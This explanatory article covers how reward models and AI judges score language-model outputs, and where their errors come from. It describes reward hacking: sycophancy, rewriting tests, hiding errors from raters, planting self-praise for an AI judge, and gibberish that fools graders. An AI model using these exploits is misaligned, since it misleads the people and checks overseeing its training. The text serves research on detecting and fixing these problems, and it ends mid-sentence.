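# Reward models and AI judges: is exploiting them gaming people or gaming a program?

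## What are reward models and AI judges, and how do they differ from a human rater or a test program?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text a numerical score. An AI judge is a language model that grades text by following written instructions. AI developers use both in place of human raters when they train other language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. They do this because training produces far more answers than people could read, and because no ordinary program can check whether, for example, a condolence letter is tactful.

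This kind of grading happens in the later part of a model's training. Developers first train a network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pretraining), then train it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. The grader can be anything that supplies a score, such as a person, a test program, a reward model, an AI judge, or a combination of these.

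### A person and a test program

Suppose a rater who does not know tax law compares two answers to a tax question. One answer is correct and full of qualifications, while the other is fluent but wrong. The rater picks the wrong answer because they believe it is correct, and would probably change the verdict if they looked up the statute.

Sycophancy is a common failure of this sort, in which the model tells people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gives the example of a model that rates a user's poem highly after writing in its private reasoning that the poem is bad. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had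 added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the effect of the clicks alone is unclear. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it.

A test program scores an answer by a fixed rule and has no beliefs that the answer could distort. For example, if the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the program might run the function on three lists and compare each result with a stored answer. The score is 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise, and a confident comment at the top of the code doesn't change it. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward because a computer can establish it by a rule such as an exact match with a known answer or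 a set of tests that the code must pass. But a policy can still earn full marks without sorting anything, by writing a function that checks for the three test lists and returns the stored answers.

This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score that training optimizes (the proxy reward) in a way that fails its designers' purpose. In an older example that Anthropic retells, an AI playing a boat-racing game collected points by circling the checkpoints forever instead of finishing the course. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts sycophancy as one form of reward hacking, alongside padding answers and rewriting the tests. The term therefore doesn't specify whether the exploit worked on a person or on software. That is obvious for the tax answer and the sorting function, but not for a reward model, because of how developers make one.

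### How human choices become a reward model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe. Developers start by collecting prompts and sampling two or more answers to each from a language model. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. For each pair, the developers record only which answer the rater chose. They ask for comparisons because people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, and do so more reliably.

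The developers then take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer to it. This layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number, the score. At first the number means nothing. Training gives it a meaning through the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

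P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

The right-hand side is the logistic function. For example, if the network gives answer A to "Why is the sky blue?" a score of 2.4 and answer B a score of 1.4, then d = 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1 / 1.37, so the predicted chance that a rater will choose A is about 73%. That chance would be 50% if d were 0, about 88% if d were 2 and about 95% if d were 3.

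The training penalty for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and the algorithm widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the algorithm pushes the scores the other way nearly three times as hard. Developers usually go through the whole dataset only once, because further passes tend to make the network memorize its examples.

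The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would give the same 73%, so a score of 2.4 alone doesn't measure how good an answer is. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure. It recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training and by the behavior it later produces. A gap of 1 reflects a 73–27 split among raters but not the reason for it. The gap would be the same whether every rater leaned slightly toward A or a quarter of them firmly preferred B because they had noticed an error that the rest missed.

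Once the reward model predicts choices well enough, developers typically freeze its weights and use it as the grader. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm favors those that score above the average for their prompt. To limit the damage from a flawed score, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policy's outputs from where they started.

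In the basic version of this loop, raters no longer take part. The reward model's weights were fitted to their choices between older answers. As the policy drifts toward new kinds of answer, the reward model scores those too, even when they are unlike anything in the comparisons. A person shown strange but high-scoring text could stop and ask what was going on, but the frozen reward model can't. If the raters had a weakness for fluent nonsense, the reward model will have learned it from their choices. A wrong score can therefore come from the raters' own mistake or from the reward model's failure to imitate them accurately, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

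### Judges that work from written text

An AI judge needs no special dataset of comparisons. The developer writes instructions and sends them to a language model with the prompt and the answers. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Under these instructions, the judge must compare two answers impartially on qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, without favoring either for its length or position, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict. For training, a single score for each answer is often more convenient. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to rate each answer from 1 to 10, then rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1.

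Human judgment shapes such a judge through its instructions, which are usually short, and through its earlier training, which includes pretraining on human writing and, in most cases, later training that included human preferences. The person who wrote the prompt supplied the instruction to disregard length, but what counts as "depth" comes almost entirely from the judge's training, and nobody wrote it down.

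A rubric spells out more of the standard as a list of criteria, usually weighted, that the judge checks one by one. One of Lambert's examples is for a prompt that asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its first criterion requires exactly five distinct artifacts, and another requires the answer to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common set-up, in which the judge returns a yes or a no for each criterion and a simple formula combines the verdicts into one reward.

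People do not necessarily write the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had language models draft 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, which served as a proxy for an expert's supervision. They then compared sources on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Policies trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained on AI-written rubrics with a reference answer 35.9%. Without the reference answer the figure fell to 32.0%, and with a bare 1-to-10 rating in place of a rubric it was 23.9%. The expert's knowledge evidently helped, and it could enter through a model answer as well as through a hand-written list. (A benchmark that itself scores by rubric is, admittedly, home ground for the method.)

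The same researchers point out that a verifiable reward is formally a rubric with a single criterion, which a program checks. However, *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. A person can read what the criterion about intrigue requires, but whether an answer meets it depends on what a language model outputs on that occasion.

A constitution is a written statement of principles that applies to all prompts, whereas a rubric usually applies to one. Anthropic introduced the method of training with a constitution in 2022 as Constitutional AI. In the grading step, a language model receives a prompt, two answers labeled A and B, and a principle from the constitution, and outputs the letter of the answer that fits the principle better. In early versions, the developers checked which letter the model gave the higher probability. These verdicts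 replace the human choices in the recipe above. The developers fit a reward model to them with the same formula and train the policy against that reward model. Grading with the constitution is therefore often finished before reinforcement learning begins.

The result is a reward model trained on AI labels, and developers can make one with any AI judge, with or without a constitution. As software it is identical to a reward model trained on human choices, but the errors in the labels differ. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Tired human raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. An AI judge that favors bulleted lists will favor them in every label, and the reward model will learn that preference as though it were part of quality. Wang and colleagues describe the target of such training as a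 compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, so even a perfect copy of the labels would be two steps removed from any person.

| Grader | Where human judgment enters | What runs during training |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Directly, in each verdict | Nothing; a person decides |
| Test program | In the choice of tests and stored answers | Fixed code |
| Reward model on human choices | In the labels | A neural network that outputs one number |
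| Prompted AI judge | In short instructions and the judge's own training data | A language model that writes a verdict |
| AI judge with a rubric | In the criteria and weights, or a reference answer behind them; also the judge's training data | A language model that checks each criterion, plus arithmetic |
| AI judge with a constitution | In the principles and the judge's training data | Often only a reward model fitted to the judge's verdicts |
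| Reward model on AI labels | At one remove, through whatever shaped the labeling model | A neural network that outputs one number |

### Which graders developers use in 2025 and 2026

All of these are in use, mostly in combination. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a classic reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on human preference pairs, with the Bradley–Terry formula and a 72-billion-parameter language model as the base. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, supports both this kind and a newer one, the generative reward model, which writes a critique of the answer before scoring it. The newer kind falls between a reward model and an AI judge, because it produces text as a judge does but is trained on human choices to grade answers. Lambert reports that AI feedback has become a default method in the research literature, while companies still regard human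 data as a major advantage. Anthropic continues to train with a constitution.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek moved further from the classic recipe with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It kept rules and test cases for tasks a program can check, but for other tasks it replaced conventional reward models with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. This grader is the policy itself, which DeepSeek trains to judge and to answer at the same time, using only a small set of human annotations. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a related method. The model ranks its own answers in pairs against several sets of rubrics, some written by staff, and training keeps updating its judging with results from tasks that have verifiable answers. Other researchers have trained with several judges at once and used the disagreement between them as part of the training signal,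 as in *Judging the Judges* (2026).

Some of the newest systems have graders that change during training, so describing graders as frozen is a simplification. These changes come from more computation, with very little fresh human judgment. Moonshot's pipeline also has a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Such a claim wouldn't affect a program that counts words, but it might mislead a hurried human reader, and Moonshot evidently thought it might mislead a language model too.

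## What makes an exploit a case of gaming human beliefs or of gaming a program?

Separating the raters' mistakes from the reward model's own takes three scores for the same answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, define all three (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). R* is the true quality of the answer, which in practice means the verdict of experts with no time limit. R_human is the rating that individual people give under ordinary conditions, when they are short of time. R_train is the score that training uses, a cheap automatic substitute for R_human. The total error in the training score then splits in two:

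R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*)

The right-hand side subtracts R_human and adds it back, so the equation holds for any values. The first bracket is grader error, which arises because the grader departs from the raters. The second is label error, which the raters would have made too.

This example adds a third answer to the two answers to the tax question and gives all three invented scores from 0 to 10. In practice, a developer would first have to align the raw reward-model scores with human ratings on a set of ordinary answers. The careful answer is correct and the persuasive answer is wrong. The new, quirky answer has little content, but it opens with a word that happens to raise the reward model's score and means nothing to the raters.

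| Answer | R* | R_human | R_train | Grader error | Label error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 7 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Persuasive | 2 | 8 | 7 | −1 | +6 | +5 |
| Quirky | 4 | 4 | 9 | +5 | 0 | +5 |

The persuasive and quirky answers both score 5 points too high, and training favors the quirky one because it has the top score of 9. Suppose the developers repair the reward model until it matches the raters exactly. The careful answer then scores 7, the persuasive one 8 and the quirky one 4, so training favors the persuasive answer. The careful answer wins only once the raters judge correctly. A developer who checked only that the quirky answer's odd opening word had gone would report a success, even though the policy had moved from exploiting the reward model to misleading the raters.

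Quirks like this do occur. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a counseling model against a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment with short stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt. The readers whose choices trained the story grader are very unlikely to have wanted that.

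Wen and colleagues consider exploits of R_train alone less harmful than exploits of R_human, because people who recognize a bad answer can reject it. They also consider them easier to learn. The policy receives R_train directly during training, whereas an exploit of R_human has to carry over to people whose ratings the policy never receives. (Their own experiment found that it can.)

R_human is less reliable than a column of single digits suggests. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement rates of only 63% to 77% among raters and between raters and researchers. The form of the question also affects the labels. In one of the survey's examples, action A is always worth 1 to a rater and action B is worth 10, but the rater overlooks B's benefit 60% of the time and counts it as 0.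 A therefore wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons, so a reward model ranks it higher. If the same rater gave scores instead, B would average 4 and rank well above A. Any measurement of label error therefore has to specify who the raters are, how long they have and what they must answer.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater who reasons sensibly can mislabel an AI agent's work after seeing only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem. In its main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit, on a user's computer. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of it. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error.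 If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, a log that doesn't mention CUDA looks better than one that shows a failed installation, and training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

The mathematics adds the rater's belief to the Bradley–Terry formula. G(s) is the true value of a sequence of events s, and o is what the rater observes of it. The belief B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to each sequence that could have produced o, and the rater compares options by their expected value under that belief. If each sequence always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, ordinary training recovers G_obs, the value that events appear to have, instead of G. The best policy by this standard maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs, when it should maximize J, the average of G.

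The reward model here reproduces the rater's judgments perfectly, so grader error is zero and the whole gap between G_obs and G is label error.

Lang and colleagues split that gap by its sign. Overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. So G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Suppose that neither the truly best policy nor the policy that looks best to the rater is best by both standards. Moving from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J, so the average of E⁺ − E⁻ must rise. This requires average overestimation to go up, average underestimation to go down, or both.

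Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when overestimation and J_obs both go up, as with the hidden error message. They call it overjustification when underestimation and true value both go down: the agent puts effort into displaying good work and does less of it as a result. They compare this to a PhD student who fills the whole weekly meeting with proof of last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what comes next. They prove that at least one of the two must occur. "Deceptive" here refers to the effect on the rater. They borrow a definition of deception that doesn't mention intention: the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

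A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could undo some of this. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden, so the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two outcomes, however much data the developer collects. In four small simulations where ordinary learning failed every time, a version that accounted for the rater's belief found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that the feedback would not be enough to determine the best policy.

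### When people write the standard down

An AI judge with a rubric has no ratings to imitate, so the middle score has to be something else. Call it R_text, the score that the written criteria would give if someone applied them correctly:

R_train − R* = (R_train − R_text) + (R_text − R*)

The first bracket is again grader error, because the judge has misapplied the text. The second is criteria error, which remains even if the judge applies the text perfectly.

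The blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives an example in which a user asks for a haiku about nature and says the grade will depend on its syllables and the number of nature words. The answer is "tree" five times, then "Sky river mountain river", then "leaf" five times. The lines have five, seven and five syllables, and every word is a nature word, so a judge that counts correctly has to give it full marks.

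People wrote those criteria, so the error comes from people, as label error does. But nobody had to believe anything false. Whoever wrote the criteria would immediately see that the poem is bad and say that this wasn't what they meant. The rater fooled by the tax answer, by contrast, would defend the verdict until someone showed them the statute. Criteria error is therefore closer to the sorting function that returned three stored answers, which also exploited the difference between what people wanted and what they wrote down. According to Baldo and colleagues, a rubric rewards only what its writers thought, or were prompted, to include.

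Some cases are hard to classify. Someone writing a rubric may wrongly believe that a tax deduction exists and make it a criterion. The rubric then contains a false belief that every later grading will repeat. It can also be unclear how to apply a criterion correctly. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate AI answers with a shared, calibrated rubric. Where competent people disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, there may be no fact about whether the judge misapplied the criterion or the criterion was too vague to apply.

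### The dispute over "reward hacking"

The usual vocabulary doesn't distinguish gaming human beliefs from gaming a program. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) uses "reward hacking" for any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly, and counts user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests as proxies. Cassidy Laidlaw's talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes reward hacking as something people know when they see it but find hard to define formally, partly because nobody can write down the true reward.

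*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term refers to two different things. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces a behavior that scores well but that the developers didn't want. Identifying this requires knowing which reward the model was trained on. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task it was given in words, for instance by overwriting the tests, regardless of how it learned to do so. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. The post cites work in which models learned to game tasks even though the labels on their training outcomes were perfect.

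METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses "reward hacking" in the looser sense. In a footnote quoted in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, it applies the term to any cheating, but notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR treats the cheating as evidence that the models learned to cheat for reward in training. The reply is that this is one of several plausible causes. For example, a model might have learned persistence from sound rewards and carried it too far.

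This dispute is about where a behavior came from, which is a separate question from whether it games people or a program. Misspecified-reward exploitation includes sycophancy, which many raters approve of. It also includes exploiting a reward model's preference for the word "genuinely", which is stronger than its developers intended and could be purely an accident of the network. Agreeing on better terms would not settle whose judgment had failed.

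### Four answers

On one view, a reward model is a stored copy of human judgment, so exploiting it is an indirect way of gaming people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a closely related idea, using a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and picks plans whose predicted footage people would rate well. A plan that tampers with the camera could get a top rating. To catch this, the developers train a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

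Training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator would put what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. A human simulator would answer with what a person would conclude from the footage. The two agree whenever people judge correctly. But people supplied the training answers, so any mistakes in those answers favor the human simulator, which reproduces them. If there are no mistakes, both reporters fit the data equally well.

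Although a reporter isn't a reward model, the same reasoning applies to both. Training penalizes a reward model whenever it departs from the raters' choices, even when those choices are mistaken. A reward model that fit the choices perfectly would be a human simulator with a numerical output, and the only way to exploit it would be to exploit what people would conclude. But training only pushes the model to match people's judgments on answers that resemble the ones they compared, so it may not match them on other answers.

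*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) supports the view that a reward model is a fixed function, so exploiting it is gaming a program. The paper concerns meaningless strings that get high scores from reward models, and contrasts them with more familiar exploits in readable text, such as excessive length. A person who read the gibberish would not come to believe anything. Casper and colleagues likewise report that language models often drift into nonsensical text when developers leave out the KL penalty.

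Whether an exploit games people or a program depends on what determines the program's output. This is why a broader version of the argument fails, which holds that any exploit of a reward model must be an exploit of software because the model's weights are frozen. A program that looks up each answer in a table of raters' verdicts and returns the verdict would be just as fixed, yet every exploit of it would be an exploit of the raters. Wen and colleagues came close to building such a program for a coding task, where their training reward was a pair of simple unit tests chosen to resemble the checks that people run.

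The way Casper and colleagues organize their survey suggests that an exploit games something that inherits the failures of both people and programs, though they don't ask which kind an individual exploit belongs to. They list problems with human feedback separately from problems with the reward model. In the section on human feedback, they write that "humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed". For example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move into its raters' line of sight instead, because the raters saw flat images and couldn't tell the difference. In the section on the reward model, they argue that it can go wrong even when every label is correct, because many different functions fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data. They class both problems as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a method that is no longer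 RLHF.

They also point out a weakness in the usual check on a reward model, which is to train a policy against it and have people judge the results. The check can catch quirky answers, but it will tend to pass persuasive ones because it relies on human approval, just as the training labels did.

Some exploits fit neither description. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions a model that, knowing an AI judge will grade its response, inserts a sentence saying that the response deserves a high score. A human rater would probably find this ridiculous, and a test program would ignore it. It can work only on a grader that processes language and can be influenced by the text it is grading. Wang and colleagues have a category for such cases, evaluator-level exploitation, in which the policy learns to manipulate the judge. They connect it to co-adaptation, in which a policy and grader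 that both change during training can settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

In the same survey, Wang and colleagues make the best case for not caring which answer is right. They argue that the core problem is the same whatever the source of the reward. Human labels, AI judges and test programs all compress a rich set of aims into a simple score, and optimization exploits whatever the score leaves out. They therefore study the total gap between true and proxy reward without dividing it by source. That may be enough to explain why exploits appear, but it helps less in removing them. In the tax example, the same 5-point error calls for a better copy of the raters if the copy is at fault, and for better-informed raters if the raters are mistaken.

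### Does an AI judge have beliefs to game?

A human rater can be wrong about tax law, but it is harder to establish whether an AI judge can be wrong in the same sense. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI's summary of the vault problem, notes that nobody has a surefire way to find out what trained models believe. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they describe the vault's predictor. They use the word because a model that correctly predicts the footage after someone has tampered with the camera must contain information about the tampering somewhere.

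A developer can test whether evidence changes the judge's verdict without deciding whether the judge has beliefs in any fuller sense. The developer could add the text of the statute to the judge's instructions and have it grade the persuasive tax answer again. If the score drops sharply, the exploit depended on missing information, much as it did with the human rater. But if an answer scores high because it opens with "Okay", it will keep that score whatever facts about tax law the developer adds.

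Whether AI judges have beliefs matters less than it first appears to when deciding if an exploit games people or a program. Even if they do, those are not human beliefs, and an exploit could mislead a judge on a point where no person would have trusted that judge. Evidence can correct a false premise but not a reaction to an opening word, so the two kinds of exploit need different remedies. The distinction probably also affects how far an exploit spreads. A false claim that gets past an AI judge because the judge lacks a statute could also get past a person who lacks the same statute.

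### Four tests

The most direct test is to show the exploit to the people who supplied the judgment and compare their choices with the share the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Suppose an answer with the quirk scores 3 points higher than the same answer without it, and experts see no difference in quality. The reward model then predicts that about 95% of raters will choose the version with the quirk. The whole gap is grader error if raters split evenly, and label error if 95% do choose that version. If 70% choose it, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 points, then that much of the gap is label error and the remaining 2.15 points are grader error.

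The original raters have usually moved on, and their replacements need the same instructions, the same time limit and no warning about the exploit. Raters who compare two replies at a time may also never object to a pattern that is only a problem across many replies. Baldo and colleagues point out, for example, that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless but starting most replies with it is a problem. If a language model wrote the rubric, whoever approved it may be the only person to ask.

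Another test is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, from different random starting points, and have each score the same answers. If only one gives the quirk a high score, the labels didn't require that score, and the error is specific to that network. Agreement is less informative, because the networks may share a base model and none was trained on gibberish, so they could all make the same mistake even if the raters' labels didn't cause it. For prompted judges, the equivalent is to give the same rubric to several language models. In related work, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known loopholes a policy exploits when it trains against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges in advance.

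Comparing scores is safer than comparing training runs, because a policy may never discover a flaw in its grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted four biases in a rubric judge, one at a time, on two datasets. Because the biases were planted, they are known to be grader errors. Policies learned to exploit the biases toward certain words and toward self-praise on both datasets. But they never exploited the tone bias on one dataset or the format bias on the other, possibly because they rarely produced text with the favored tone or format to begin with.

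Seeing which repair works also helps identify the type of error. New labels from the same raters on the policy's current answers should reduce grader error but not label error. Giving the raters more time, more evidence or access to the full log should reduce label error. Rewriting the rubric, unlike replacing the judge, should remove criteria error.

Many real repairs can't distinguish these cases. Baldo and colleagues had a language model read samples of the policy's output during training and write penalties for suspicious habits. The "Okay" habit kept growing until a penalty covered it explicitly. Such a penalty would suppress a habit whether people or only the network had favored it, so its success is little evidence of the cause. Removing one exploit may also just lead to another. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviors they had found, the policy still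 hacked it. The hidden-log example also shows that some label error remains even with a correct model of the rater.

The last test is whether the exploit works through meaning or surface form. A developer can check this by paraphrasing the answer, which changes its wording but keeps its content. If the extra score survives, it depended on what the text says; otherwise, it depended on particular words, formatting or characters. Gibberish is the clearest case of surface form, and *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* also mentions earlier work in which empty characters and malformed text exposed weaknesses in AI verifiers.

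This test is only suggestive, because people also respond to surface form. Wen and colleagues list studies in which human raters approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. A grader's quirk can also depend on meaning. For example, a reward model that overvalues stories set in space would still do so after a paraphrase removed the word "galactic".

The four answers predict different results:

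| If the grader is... | Do the raters fall for the exploit? | Do graders trained on the same data differ? | Which repair works? | Meaning or surface form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored copy of human judgment | Yes, about as often as the score predicts | Little | Better-informed raters | Whatever people respond to |
| A fixed function | Rarely | Often | More labels on new answers, or a different grader | Often surface form, including nonsense |
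| An heir to both failures | For some exploits, or in part | On some exploits | Each repair removes only its own share | Both |
| A third kind of failure | No | Little, and even judges with no data in common share it | Neither kind of new label | Meaning, but in ways that affect only language models |

The third row is the hardest to refute because almost any mixture of results would fit it. But it makes one prediction that the first two rows don't. In the tax example, after developers repair the grader, the policy should switch from exploiting quirks to persuasion, and human approval should rise while true quality stays low.

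## What happens when a model is optimized hard against a learned reward?

A policy trained against a reward model usually improves at first. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving and then get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Charting this with human raters would be very expensive, because every point on the curve needs many new judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by replacing the raters with a large reward model.

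### The gold model and its proxies

The large model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues call it the gold model because its score defined true quality for the experiment. They had a language model write 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and marked the answer in each pair that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model.

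They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so the policy's weights never change. In reinforcement learning, the weights do change. To measure how far either method had moved the policy's output, the researchers used KL divergence, which is the average of

ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

over the answers y that the optimized policy gives. Here π₀(y) is the probability of the answer before optimization and π(y) is its probability afterward. The KL divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

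KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score turned out to follow a simple curve when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α reflects how quickly the score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly the gains shrink. Both come from fitting the curve to the data, and they differ between proxies and between methods.

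Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The curve's slope is then 1 − 0.4d, which reaches zero at d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes roughly n = 1,400 samples to reach.

| d | KL (nats) | n | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |

In the experiments, the proxy's score kept rising past the peak, roughly in line with d, so a developer who saw only that score could not tell that the gold score had begun to fall. But the peak is broad. Choosing among 150 answers gives almost the same gold score as choosing among 1,400, so stopping too early lowers the gold score only slightly.

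For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where ln d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, d is about 4.5 at the peak and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. Reinforcement learning typically uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same change in score. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

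The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer than that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but training once on four times as many comparisons gave a much better proxy.

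A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy didn't exploit the proxy's flaws any sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training sooner. It raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

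They also used their formula to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Suppose training runs in k equal stages, with developers collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy between stages, and the coefficients stay the same throughout. The gold score then becomes d(α − β ln d + β ln k), an improvement of βd ln k over a single stage. The benefit grows only with the logarithm of k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. They calculated this result rather than measuring it, and it must fail when k is large enough, since the formula doesn't hold for very short stages.

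### Whose error the curve measures

In this experiment, the proxy's score is R_train, and the gold model's score is both R_human and R*. Label error is therefore zero by construction, and the whole gap is grader error. Even with 90,000 comparisons that were consistent and correct by the experiment's own standard, the proxies differed from the gold model in ways a policy could exploit. This is strong evidence against the idea that a reward model is just a stored copy of its raters' judgment.

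The experiment can't show how much of the overoptimization in real training is of this kind. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels can also differ from what people actually want, and that their experiment leaves this out. The gold model was trained on human comparisons, so it probably inherited some of the raters' weaknesses, and the experiment would have counted an answer that exploited them as a real improvement. The grader error could also be larger in practice than in the experiment, because the proxies and the gold model were all versions of GPT-3 and may have shared quirks that comparing them wouldn't reveal.

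Gao and colleagues use Goodhart's law to explain why the gold score falls: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish several ways this can happen. In the simplest, the proxy equals the gold score plus random noise, so picking the answer with the highest proxy score partly means picking the one with the most favorable noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, and both follow a bell curve, only half of any gain in the proxy is real. This kind of noise inflates the apparent gain but never lowers the gold score.

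The decline must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might have been better throughout the training comparisons. The proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy lengthens its answers well past the point where extra length helps.

### AI judges as proxies

The same pattern appears when the proxy is an AI judge that writes out a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was correct for 79% of new pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. They then trained a policy with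 each smaller judge, which repeatedly chose between two of the policy's own stories.

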